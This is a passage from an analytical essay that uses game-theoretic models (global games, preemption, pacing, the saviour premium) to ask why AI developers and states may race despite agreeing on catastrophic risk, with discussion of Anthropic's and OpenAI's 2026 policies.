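Two developers can therefore agree exactly on the risk and still race. Suppose both put it at 10.5%, so that a joint pause would be an equilibrium if each knew the other's estimate. If each thinks there is a 35% chance that the other's estimate is below 10% and that the other will therefore race, both race. Each then sees the other race, which appears to confirm its mistaken suspicion that the other's estimate is lower.

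A smaller doubt about the other's estimate can be enough to make both developers race if each is also unsure what the other believes about it. Suppose each developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival's estimate is below 10%, in which case the rival would race. That alone isn't enough to make the developer race. But it also thinks a rival with a higher estimate has a 15% chance of racing out of suspicion. The rival's total chance of racing is then 20% plus 15% of the remaining 80%, or 32%, which is enough to make the developer race.

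Confidence matters at the upper end too. The pessimist at 12.5% joins the race only if it is at least 96% sure that its rival will race. If it is only 90% sure, it pauses, and the optimist races alone. The joint pause fails in both cases, but the chance of catastrophe is r if the optimist races alone and 1.5r if both race.

Some arguments against slowing down are about q rather than r. For example, Bessent claimed that America couldn't pause because China wouldn't. Someone could accept that claim and still put the risk at 12%. Evidence about the danger would change that person's decision only if it pushed their estimate above the upper threshold, whereas evidence that the rival would stop could change it at once. A developer may also worry that its rival would build the technology less safely, and this game leaves out that reason to race.

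### Small differences between private estimates

The theory of global games gives a definite answer to where a developer's estimate of q comes from. Without it, almost any estimate would seem possible if the estimate depends on what the rival thinks the developer thinks, and so on without end. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) defines a global game as one in which chance determines the payoffs and each player observes them with some error.

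Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, explain the idea with Carlsson and van Damme's example of two investors. An investor who stays out gets 0. One who invests gets θ if the other also invests and θ − 1 if not, where θ describes how good the opportunity is. If both know that θ is between 0 and 1, there are two equilibria, one where both invest and one where neither does. But if each sees only its own slightly inaccurate reading of θ, there is only one equilibrium, in which each invests if its reading is above ½ and stays out if it is below. This holds however small the errors are.

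The same reasoning applies to the two developers. Suppose each developer's estimate is the true risk plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, neither has other information about the risk, and each uses its own estimate as r. A developer then thinks its rival's estimate is equally likely to be above or below its own.

A developer whose estimate is below 10% races whatever its rival does. A developer at 10.1% races if it sees at least a 7% chance that its rival will race. It sees a 36% chance that its rival's estimate is below 10%, so it races too. The same argument applies to every developer whose estimate is below about 10.3%. A developer at 10.4% must therefore expect every rival below 10.3% to race, which is enough to make it race as well. The next round of this reasoning raises the limit to about 10.6%, and each further round raises it a little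 more.

The same reasoning also works from the highest estimates down. Every developer with an estimate above 12.7% pauses. A developer at 12.5% would need to be 96% sure that its rival will race in order to race itself, but it sees a 24% chance that its rival is above 12.7% and will pause, so it pauses too. The first round of this reasoning lowers the limit above which developers pause to about 12.3%, and the second lowers it to about 12%.

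The two limits meet where a developer that gives its rival a 50% chance of racing is exactly undecided:

½(60r − 6) = ½(4 − 31.5r).

The solution is r = 10/91.5, or about 10.9%. When developers have slightly noisy private estimates, each one pauses if its estimate is above 10.9% and races if it is below. Carlsson and van Damme show that in two-player, two-action games, the surviving outcome is the one Harsanyi and Selten called risk dominant, which is roughly the one where each player makes the best reply to complete uncertainty about the other. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare give nearly the same summary.

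This weakens the claim that agreement at 10.25% would support a pause. Agreement would support one if the estimate were common knowledge, meaning that both developers know it, both know that both know it, and so on. If each instead arrives at about 10.25% privately, with even a small error, both race. Morris and Shin mention that van Damme linked this effect of a "grain of doubt" to Thomas Schelling's analysis of surprise attacks, in which two sides that would both prefer peace may each attack because they fear the other is about to.

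On their own estimates, both developers are better off with a joint pause at any risk above 1.2%, but they pause only above 10.9%. Morris and Shin find the same kind of loss in the investment example, where it is efficient for both to invest whenever θ is above 0, but the investors invest only when it is above ½.

Morris and Shin show that players can reach this outcome without working through all these rounds. They only need to estimate the payoffs, assume that the share of other players taking the action is equally likely to be anything from none to all, and choose the best reply. A cautious manager might do something like this without knowing any game theory. *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, by Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, shows that only one outcome also survives in games with more players and more choices, but that outcome may depend on the fine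 details of the errors. The 10.9% figure therefore might not apply to a race among five or six companies, even if their payoffs were similar.

*Global Games with Strategic Substitutes* describes the experimental support for this method of selecting an outcome as strong and cites studies from 2009 and 2014, but participants in an economics experiment are only a loose guide to executives deciding whether to risk a catastrophe. The assumption of slight errors also fits AI poorly. Developers' estimates differ by many percentage points, so one may be below 10%, which ends the joint pause without any chain of suspicion.

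### Talk and public information

Sharing their estimates might solve the developers' problem, depending on whether each gains from the other's investment when it stays out itself. Morris and Shin discuss a version of the investment game in which the two players can announce what they have observed before they choose. Both can report truthfully and reach the efficient outcome if neither gains in this way. But if each does gain, it wants to persuade the other to invest even when it doesn't plan to invest itself. Full honesty is then no longer an equilibrium, though announcements that reveal part of the truth may still help.

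The developers are in the second position, because each always gains when the other pauses. At an estimate of 8%, a developer that races gets 5.2 if its rival pauses and −1.6 if its rival races, a difference of 6.8. A developer that intends to race would therefore like its rival to see it as worried and about to pause. In this game, a private assurance that "we put the risk at 12% as well" deserves little trust unless the developer giving it also sacrifices something to back it up.

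Morris and Shin show that adding a public signal to the investment game can bring back several equilibria if the signal is accurate enough compared with the private ones. Players can then rely on the public signal to predict one another. For example, if the zone with two equilibria runs from 0 to 1, the public signal's error might have a standard deviation of 0.2. The outcome is then certain to be unique only if the private errors have a standard deviation below about 0.13.

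A test result that both developers can see might make a joint pause at 10.25% possible again, but not certain, because the joint race would remain an equilibrium. Public news can have more effect than its content alone would justify, because it lets each player know what the others have learned. Morris and Shin use this to explain why financial markets seem to overreact to announcements from central banks.

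Later critics have questioned how often the conditions for a single outcome hold in practice. *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* describes the objection that, where coordination matters, people's dealings usually produce public information, such as market prices, that they can use to coordinate. AI companies release models, publish some test results and announce delays, so their estimates of one another don't rest on private information alone. The prediction that developers race below 10.9% is best taken as a benchmark for the case where they have no public information.

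### A moratorium between two states

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. They consider two states that could build superintelligence, an AI system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant fields. They wrote it to answer critics who say a moratorium would always be against a state's interest. One critic, at the American Enterprise Institute, argued that the United States would hand China an enormous advantage if it stopped alone.

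Each state either pauses, which removes the risk of losing control, or races, which carries a 15% risk if that state wins. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. An uncontrolled superintelligence causes each state a loss of C, whoever built it. One state, the frontrunner, may be more capable than the other, the laggard. Uncertainty about the technology is σ. A higher σ makes both a lead in capability and the extra speed from racing less decisive.

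Like the developers, each state has two thresholds, but they apply to the cost of catastrophe instead of its probability. Let P be a state's chance of winning if both choose the same policy, and let B = 0.15/σ. If its rival pauses, the state pauses when

C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))(1 − P)/0.15 − 1.

If its rival races, it pauses only when

C ≥ 0.85W(e^B − 1)(1 − P)/0.15 − 1.

Both thresholds fall as P rises. A state that will probably win anyway gains little from racing, and a state that will probably lose gains more. With W = 1 and σ = 0.2, the formulas give these values:

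| State | Chance of winning | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two equal states | 50% | C of at least 0.8 | C of at least 2.2 |
| Frontrunner | 73% | Any C | C of at least 0.7 |
| Laggard | 27% | C of at least 1.6 | C of at least 3.6 |

Roussel and colleagues sort the possible results into four "worlds". In Safe Harmony, a joint pause is the only stable outcome. In Preemption, the only stable outcome is a race. Trust is a coordination game, in which both states prefer a joint pause to a joint race but each fears that the other will race while it pauses. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.

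For two equal states, the game changes from Preemption to Trust at a C of about 0.8, then to Safe Harmony at about 2.2, the same order as in the developers' game. Subversion requires a gap in capability. At C = 1, the frontrunner in the table is above both of its thresholds and pauses whatever the laggard does, while the laggard is below both of its own and races. The two states agree completely about how bad a catastrophe would be, but they act differently because the laggard has more to gain from racing.

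A smaller winner's advantage lowers every threshold. Greater uncertainty, measured by σ, also lowers the thresholds for equal states. If σ falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the value of C at which equal states pause even against a racing rival rises from 2.2 to 8.9. Roussel and colleagues conclude that being confident superintelligence is achievable encourages states to race.

They assume that both states face the same C and leave differences in belief to future work, conjecturing that these would matter. Their formulas suggest how. Suppose two equal states estimate C at 0.6 and 1.2. If both used the average of 0.9, a joint pause would be stable. With their own estimates, the first state always races because its estimate is below 0.8, and the second races too because it would pause only if its partner did. The same happens with the developers at 8% and 12.5%. If the second state estimated C at 3, it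 would pause alone, as the developer at 20% does.

When one state is ahead, a joint pause also depends on which state is more optimistic. For the frontrunner and laggard in the table, a joint pause is possible if the frontrunner puts C at 0.5 and the more worried laggard puts it at 2, because each will pause if the other does. If the estimates are swapped, a joint pause is impossible because the laggard always races, and the frontrunner pauses alone. Meta resembled this second case when Zuckerberg rejected an industry slowdown in September 2026, since it was still catching up, although the model is about states and his motives are uncertain.

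These calculations vary C rather than the risk estimate because the model makes the risk hard to vary on its own. The 15% figure sets both the danger of racing and how much speed a state gains by racing, so a state that believed racing was safer would also have to believe that it would gain less speed by racing.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly regard a loss of control as costly, which would bring a stable moratorium closer. They cite open letters from researchers, opinion polls, the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, and the safety institutes that governments founded afterwards. This is reasonable evidence that concern has spread, but none of it measures C for the governments that would have to pause. A general rise in concern also isn't enough, because if one of the two states still puts the cost below its lower threshold,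 it will race even if the average estimate is well within the range where a joint pause would be stable.

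## Whether agreement on a high risk would stop a race

In the game where two developers each choose once to pause or race, both pause if they share a risk estimate above 12.7%. Economists who model the race in other ways disagree about whether a shared high estimate would stop it. In one model, it makes no difference how terrible everyone agrees a catastrophe would be.

### A race in which the size of the disaster cancels out

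The finance researcher David Tan, who wrote *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two players racing to deploy AGI. The leader is the one that deploys first, at a cost of I. With probability 1 − r the AGI is safe and worth V, of which the follower gets a share S. With probability r it causes a disaster that costs each player D, whoever deployed it. The expected payoffs are

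leader: (1 − r)(1 − S)V − rD − I

follower: (1 − r)SV − rD.

In Tan's model, a player deploys as soon as leading is worth more than following. Both payoffs contain −rD, so it cancels when he sets them equal, and the deployment threshold is

V = I/((1 − r)(1 − 2S)).

With a cost (I) of 10, a risk (r) of 10% and no payoff for the follower, the first player deploys once V reaches 11.1, whatever the value of D. Yet deployment has a positive expected value, counting the possible disaster, only when V is above (I + rD)/(1 − r), which is 16.7 if D is 50 and 66.7 if D is 500. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", because players in it deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. A worse disaster widens the region. At V = 12 and D = 500, which is inside it, the leader expects −49.2 and the follower −50, so each player would rather lead.

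The probability of disaster doesn't cancel completely, because a leader whose AGI fails wins no prize. If both players raise their estimate of r from 10% to 50%, the deployment threshold rises from 11.1 to 20. But a higher risk estimate makes little difference when the prize is very large. If V were 1,000, the players would deploy at any shared risk estimate below 99%.

The result also depends on the winner taking everything. If the follower received a quarter of the prize, the threshold at a 10% risk would double to 22.2. With D = 50, a planner who counted both players' losses would choose the same threshold.

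### What changes when both players can wait

The follower's payoff is what a player gets when its rival has already deployed. Tan doesn't compare leading with the outcome in which neither player deploys. The table, which uses V = 12 and D = 500, adds that outcome and gives it a value of zero. If both try to deploy, each has an even chance of being first.

| | Rival waits | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
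| Player waits | 0 | −50 |
| Player deploys | −49.2 | −49.6 |

This is a coordination game. A player that expects its rival to deploy gains 0.4 by deploying too, but a player that expects its rival to wait loses 49.2 by deploying. It should therefore deploy only if it is more than 99.2% sure that its rival will. If D were 50, it would need to be only 91.3% sure. So once both players can wait, agreement on a larger disaster favors restraint, and Tan's suicide region becomes a range in which waiting and racing are both stable.

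Tan's own comparison with nuclear deterrence supports this reading. The two cases differ only in what happens to the side that waits. In a nuclear standoff, he gives a state that doesn't strike first a payoff of about zero, because the status quo survives. The threshold for striking then rises with D, and if the follower gets no prize, it has the same formula as the point at which the expected gain from deploying AGI equals the expected loss.

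Tan defends the omission by saying that his model concerns a race already under way, in which the rival's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". This is reasonable when nothing can stop the rival, but it doesn't show that two players who can both stop would keep going. He also accepts that a leader would weigh the full downsides again if reliable monitoring showed that its rival couldn't deploy for a long time, although he expects a sprint once either gets close to deploying.

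*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, presents a model that allows for joint restraint from the start. Two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated programme. The first to reach AGI gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If only one country accelerates, the other has a chance x of being first, where x is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the extra danger.

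Accelerating alone raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this is more than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, they are in a coordination game. With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, the gain is 16, and the payoffs at two levels of c are:

| Outcome for a country | c = 10 | c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose baseline | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 66 | 46 |
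| Only its rival accelerates | 34 | 14 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

At c = 30, joint restraint is stable, but so is a joint race. If its rival accelerates, a country gains 16 by accelerating too, however large c is, because it loses c either way. Tan found the same cancellation. Abraham and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about the effect of a worse disaster because they also consider what a country does when its rival holds back.

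Agreement on a high c therefore makes restraint possible in their model but does not guarantee it. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the United States and China would also need common knowledge of the danger and ways to verify each other's conduct. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) similarly call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that the case for racing assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first, and that these same assumptions imply a race would be extremely dangerous. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026), at RAND, models a series of games in which risks accumulate over time and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

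Developers also earn money before anyone reaches AGI, which can undermine restraint even when c is high. In a repeated version of the RAND model, AGI arrives in each round with some probability, and otherwise the countries collect a return on their progress so far. Suppose the chance of AGI is 10% a round and each country sticks to one programme throughout. At c = 30, joint restraint is stable only if a country that accelerates alone earns less than about 1.6 extra per round. If the chance is 50%, the limit rises to 14, because the danger is closer and there are fewer rounds to profit from. Two countries could therefore agree completely about a distant catastrophe and still accelerate for the earlier profits.

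### Whether a limited disaster would slow the race

Tan argues that a smaller AI disaster would raise developers' estimates of D but barely change their behaviour, because D cancels. Some people expect such a "warning shot" to frighten developers into cooperating. Tan's examples include a trading system that sets off a financial crash and a program that cuts power to hospitals to balance the electricity grid. He thinks such an event would help only if it led governments to change the payoffs, for instance by making developers liable for unsafe deployment or by sharing the prize. He adds that it could even speed up a developer that believes it is safer than its rivals.

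This claim also depends on the model leaving out joint waiting. If that option were included and an event raised both players' estimates of D from 50 to 500, each player would be willing to wait unless almost certain that the other would deploy. A warning shot could also raise r, which increases the deployment threshold even in the original model. Because a warning shot happens in public, each developer knows that its rivals have seen it.

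The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a small disaster of this kind, and Amodei cited it when he called for slower development. This shows that a warning shot can change what a developer asks for, but a developer gives up much less by calling for a slowdown than by slowing down on its own. Tan's argument remains a good reason not to rely on fear by itself, especially when a developer believes nothing will stop its rivals.

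### Racing and pacing over time

A developer can revisit its choice between racing and waiting. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change their speed at any moment, from a full stop to a maximum. Safety, which stands for the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed fraction g of the maximum speed. Neither firm is in danger while the more advanced one is level with safety or behind it. Once that firm moves ahead of safety, both face a hazard (a chance of disaster per unit of time), which may grow as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

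"Pacing" here means keeping the leading technology level with safety. Racing makes a firm's own profits grow at a rate α and its rival's shrink at a rate β, so if both race, each firm's profits grow at α − β. If both pace, they grow at only g times that rate. When the hazard is constant, joint racing is worth more than joint pacing if the hazard is below

(1 − g)(α − β).

A firm that races gets at least the payoff it would get if both firms raced, whatever its rival does, so permanent joint pacing cannot be an equilibrium below this cutoff.

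The other cutoff applies to a firm that is ahead of a rival that always races. By slowing down, the leader gives up (1 − g)α in growth, because the rival's progress hurts it whether or not it slows down. If the hazard exceeds this amount, the leader does better by staying level with safety until its rival catches up. It is then no longer an equilibrium for both firms to always race, but it is still an equilibrium for both to pace. Between the two cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria.

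The table gives the three regions for α = 20% and β = 10% a year, which are invented figures.

| Speed of safety progress | Only racing | Racing or pacing | Only pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the maximum | Below 5% a year | 5% to 10% | Above 10% |
| Three quarters | Below 2.5% | 2.5% to 5% | Above 5% |
| Nine tenths | Below 1% | 1% to 2% | Above 2% |

In the top row, two firms that agree on a hazard of 4% a year will race, although this means a 33% chance of disaster within ten years, which most people would call high. The firms accept this risk because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if firms also counted the harm to society.

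Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs because firms give up less growth by keeping level with safety. At a hazard of 4%, pacing becomes possible when safety advances at three quarters of the maximum speed. But faster progress doesn't guarantee pacing. When the hazard rises steadily with the gap, racing can still be an equilibrium at some hazard levels even if safety advances almost as fast as capability can. Patience also favours pacing if the hazard grows with the gap, because a patient firm gives more weight to the greater danger later in the race. With a constant hazard, as in the table, patience doesn't affect the cutoffs.

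Better safety can also encourage recklessness. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model two states that can use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. Making a powerful version safer may persuade a state to use it instead of a weaker version that is safer still, so total risk can rise. Beyond a certain level of safety, further improvements always reduce total risk. Safety progress can therefore make immediate use more attractive, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model it reduces the losses from waiting.

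Agreement may also come too late. Models that are already ahead of safety stay dangerous during a pause, so firms that pause face both the hazard and slower growth until safety catches up. Suppose the hazard is 8% a year, safety advances at half the maximum speed and the firms discount future profits at 15% a year. According to Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, two equally advanced firms using the pacing strategy will pause only if safety can catch up within about 2.3 years. If catching up would take longer, both keep racing, even though they would have paced if they had started level with safety.

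### What rivals know about each other

Two firms can hold each other to a slower pace by threatening to race. Each goes slowly as long as the other does, and if either speeds up, both race from then on. The threat is weaker if a firm can train models in secret, because its rival will not notice that it is racing until the models are released. By then the firm has a lead that the rival cannot close.

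If safety again advances at half the maximum speed and the discount rate is still 15%, firms facing a hazard of 5.5% a year can sustain joint pacing only if they reveal new models within about one year. The longest workable delay is about two years at a hazard of 6% and about eight years at 8%. Secrecy therefore matters most when the firms only slightly prefer pacing to racing. Above the upper cutoff, firms can sustain pacing whatever the delay, and below the lower cutoff even immediate disclosure doesn't help. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

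Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, assumes that a firm that stops cannot start again. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, agreement on the hazard does limit the race. At some level of technology, a firm left racing alone would choose to stop, so its rival can stop first at that level, knowing that the other will follow. In one example, with time measured in years, both firms stop by year 3.5. Doubling the hazard at every stage lowers this limit to 1.7 years, and if the hazard is four times as high, neither firm starts.

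The limit can fail if a firm is slow to learn that its rival has stopped. The firm that stops then falls behind while the other keeps racing, unaware of the stop, and the danger continues in the meantime. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, even though both know the risk.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that doubt each other's rationality. Each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops, but the danger is so great that either would stop at once if it knew the other would too. When trust is low, every equilibrium leads to disaster. At intermediate levels, both immediate stopping and an endless race are possible. When trust is high, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. Faster news of the other firm's actions doesn't always help at intermediate levels, because a firm then loses less by waiting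 for the other to stop first. If both wait, they may fail to stop early when they could have with slower news. Even faster news makes it safe again to stop first.

A firm may know whether its rival is racing but not how capable that rival is. In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, public knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, show that this result depends on assuming that even a tiny lead guarantees victory. Under that assumption, if two rivals are equal, skipping a small safety precaution raises a firm's chance of winning from 50% to 100%. If luck also matters, skipping it might raise the chance only to 55%, which may not be worth the danger.

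Learning about a rival has two opposite effects in their model. Competitors that discover they are close may cut corners to win, while those that discover they are far apart have less reason to. The second effect is stronger when small leads are less decisive, and public information is then often safer than private information. As a historical example of harm from ignorance, they cite the American atomic bomb project, which put speed ahead of safety partly because of uncertainty about Germany's progress.

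The danger from a competitor that is behind also depends on how hostile the two are to each other. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a moderately hostile or very weak laggard waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology. A highly hostile laggard that is fairly close takes the risk while still behind, so the danger falls if it catches up. Even if every developer agrees about the risk, then, whether it would be safer for Meta, for instance, to fall behind or to catch up may depend on how much Meta minds losing.

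### If the firms place the hazard in different regions

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, both firms know the same hazard, so what happens when they disagree is an inference from the model, not one of its results. In the top row of the table, the cutoffs are 5% and 10% a year. Suppose that the firms start level with each other and with safety, and that one puts the hazard at 4% and the other at 8%. Each knows the other's estimate but keeps its own.

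At a discount rate of 15%, the optimist values permanent joint pacing at 10 times its current yearly profit and joint racing at 11.1 times. Since it can secure the racing payoff whatever the pessimist does, it will not pace permanently. The pessimist values joint pacing at 10 times its current yearly profit and joint racing at 7.7 times. If both had held the average estimate of 6%, joint pacing would have been an equilibrium. As in the two-developer game, the lower estimate determines whether joint pacing can be an equilibrium.

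Once the optimist races, the pessimist cannot reduce the danger by slowing down, because the hazard depends only on the more advanced firm. Slowing down would only lose it profits. This holds even if the pessimist puts the hazard at 12%, a level at which a shared estimate would support only pacing. In the two-developer game, by contrast, a sufficiently worried developer pauses even if its rival races, because a second racer makes a catastrophe more likely.

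Real AI development probably lies somewhere between these assumptions. A second company that trains dangerous models adds another chance of an accident, and Emery and colleagues argue that the losers' systems could also do significant harm. If so, a worried firm can lower the risk somewhat by slowing down even when it is not ahead, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model it can do so only while it leads. In that model, a pessimist at 12% that starts with a lead would stay level with safety until the optimist caught up, and would then race too.

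## Why worried developers stay in the race

The pessimist in Fudenberg and Koh's model races alongside its rival because slowing down would only cost it profits. Worried developers usually give a less selfish reason for carrying on. They say that if they left, they would lose their influence over how the industry behaves, and less careful companies or governments would build the same systems.

Dario Amodei has made this case most fully. In his September essay, he wrote that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers. In the November sequel, he explains how Anthropic was meant to reduce the risk from other companies' models as well as its own, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic would publish safety techniques that others could adopt, and its good practices would attract staff whom rivals also wanted. He asks new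 recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025), a Big Technology profile, adds that he hopes the company's size will help him influence the industry's direction.

### Influence against added competition

Staying in the race lowers the overall risk only if the developer's influence removes more danger than its competition adds. Suppose that if a worried developer quits, a rival will build the first very powerful system with a 20% risk of catastrophe. If it stays, it has a 25% chance of being first, and its own system would carry a risk of only 10%. Its example also lowers the rivals' risk by 2 percentage points. But one more competitor makes everyone hurry, which adds c points whoever wins. The total risk if it stays is

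0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 18% + c = 16% + c.

Staying therefore helps if c is below 4 points. More generally, let w be the developer's chance of being first, g the number of points by which it is safer than its rivals, and m the number of points by which it makes them safer. Staying helps if

wg + (1 − w)m > c.

The first term is the benefit of winning in place of a less careful rival, and the second is the benefit of influence. If the developer is wrong about being safer, g is zero and the left side falls from 4 points to 1.5.

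Some evidence suggests that m is above zero. Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and other leading companies then wrote their own, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. In 2026 OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, although thezvi reports that neither company has fully delivered it. Anthropic's practices spread, but this doesn't show how much danger they remove.

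Influence over the law could even increase the danger if a company used it to weaken the rules. Under the leaked bill that Anthropic had promoted, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. According to critics cited in the newsletter Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, the bill would also have overridden parts of a California safety law that Anthropic had endorsed. In his November essay, Amodei instead asked for federal rules that would let states set stricter ones.

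The other side of the comparison, c, is harder to measure. Amodei accepts that being ahead accelerates the field. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Tech Trenches, METR found that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before, and attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. This is evidence that Anthropic has sped itself up, but c depends on how much faster its rivals go as a result, which nobody has measured.

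A company can also seek influence without trying to lead. Amodei says the Race to the Top still works from behind, though less powerfully, and thezvi takes this as a reason not to push the frontier, since Anthropic's racing makes others race too. Suppose the developer in the example adds 3 points of risk as a leader but still reduces risk by 1 point overall. In second place it adds only 1 point, and its chance of being first falls to 10%. If its influence stays at 2 points, the net reduction grows to 1.8 points, so it should drop back. If its influence halves, the net reduction is 0.9 points and leading is slightly better. Their disagreement therefore depends partly on how much influence a developer loses when it falls behind, and partly on thezvi's view that even Anthropic's standards are woefully inadequate.

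Someone could consistently think that founding Anthropic was a mistake and that closing it now would be another. Its founders' departure from OpenAI in 2021 added a competitor, and the two companies now compete fiercely (Fortune, *'Gambling with our lives'*, 2026). But if Anthropic closed today, its rivals might hire its staff and keep up their speed, so much of the added risk would remain.

### The saviour premium

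The benefit of winning in place of a less careful rival can make a developer race harder as its fear grows. Tan works this out in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* by changing one assumption of his baseline model, in which both players were equally safe. Let π_self be a developer's estimate of the chance of a safe outcome if it deploys AGI first, and π_rival its estimate if its rival does. As before, V is the prize, I the cost of deploying and D the loss that a catastrophe causes each player. If the winner takes the whole prize, the payoffs are

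leader: π_self V − (1 − π_self)D − I

follower: −(1 − π_rival)D.

Subtracting the second from the first gives the advantage of leading:

π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival).

The last term is what Tan calls the saviour premium, the extra value a developer sees in being first because it believes its rival would be less safe. The loss D no longer cancels out. The developer deploys once the advantage is above zero, which happens when V exceeds

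(I − D(π_self − π_rival))/π_self.

With I = 10 and π_self = 0.9, the threshold is 11.1 if the rival is equally safe. If the developer puts π_rival at 0.8 and D at 50, the premium is 5 and the threshold falls to 5.6. At D = 100, the premium is 10, which equals I, so the threshold is zero. The table extends the calculation.

| Believed chance that the rival's AGI is safe | D = 50 | D = 100 | D = 200 |
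|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5.6 | 0 | Below 0 |
| 0.85 | 8.3 | 5.6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| 0.95 | 13.9 | 16.7 | 22.2 |

In the top right cell, the developer would deploy even a system worth nothing to it, because it expects to lose 30 if it leads and 40 if it follows. So the most worried developer may race hardest, but only if it thinks it is safer than its rival. In the bottom row, the developer thinks its rival is safer, so the same fear makes it wait longer.

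These thresholds still leave out the possibility that neither player deploys. If both can wait, with V = 12 and D = 500, a player that considers its rival equally safe deploys only if it is more than 99.2% sure that the rival will. If it instead puts π_rival at 0.8, it expects −49.2 if it deploys alone, −100 if only the rival deploys, and −74.6 if both try and each has an even chance of being first. Deploying gains it 25.4 if the rival deploys and loses it 49.2 if the rival waits, so it deploys if it is more than 66% sure that the rival will. That threshold never rises above 67%, however large D becomes. Even when both players can wait, a larger D therefore does much less to deter a player that considers its rival less safe than itself.

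If two developers each believe they are the safer one, at least one is wrong, and both may be. Suppose each puts its own chance of a safe outcome at 0.9 and its rival's at 0.8, when both are really 0.85. With D = 50, each will deploy once the prize reaches 5.6, although with accurate beliefs each would wait until it reached 11.8. Developers can make this mistake honestly, because each sees its own precautions in detail but mostly sees its rivals' accidents and published policies. OpenAI admitted in November that it didn't know whether other labs followed comparable standards.

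A developer could correct for this, much as a sensible bidder lowers its bid at an auction. If it is 75% sure that π_rival is 0.8, and thinks the figure might otherwise be 1, its average estimate is 0.85 and its threshold at D = 50 rises from 5.6 to 8.3. If it is at most 50% sure, the premium disappears.

Tan says that Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman all use the same reasoning, each justifying acceleration by the belief that he would develop AI more safely than others. Musk presented xAI as a corrective to OpenAI and Google, a claim Altman could hardly accept. But Tan reports Altman as arguing that AGI led by American democracy is the only hedge against authoritarian alternatives. Altman and Amodei could both be right that their companies would be safer than an authoritarian government, and they contradict each other only if each also claims to be safer than the other.

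Tan calls this effect the unilateralist's curse. In the 2016 model by Bostrom and colleagues, a step has the same value whoever takes it, so π_rival would equal π_self and the premium would be zero. A saviour may know exactly how dangerous its own step is and still take it to forestall a rival. The saviour would have no reason to hurry if every rival visibly gave up, whereas the mistaken optimist of the 2016 model acts even though every other developer has held back.

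Amodei denies that the Race to the Top means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He relies on influencing other American companies, and makes something like the saviour's argument only about authoritarian states. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thezvi read Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* less charitably, as a commitment to racing on the ground that others would go ahead regardless. After the November essay, thezvi wanted Amodei to say plainly whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included everyone who mattered. Amodei also wants to continue because he expects great benefits from AI, not only because of rivals.

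### What Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026

A developer that stays in the race for the sake of influence should accept delays that leave it near the front and refuse those that don't. Anthropic came close to adopting this rule in its safety framework in February 2026. It had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its rivals did. It dropped that pledge, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

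In June, Anthropic argued that if one lab paused while its competitors continued, the more careful labs would only fall further behind. It said a useful pause therefore needed international coordination and a way to check that everyone complied (GSMinfo's *Anthropic закликає пригальмувати гонку ШІ, але лише за умови глобальної домовленості*, in Ukrainian). This reasoning is consistent with the influence argument, but equally consistent with not wanting to lose customers. The change also weakened the example Anthropic was setting, because rivals that had copied its framework could now copy the retreat.

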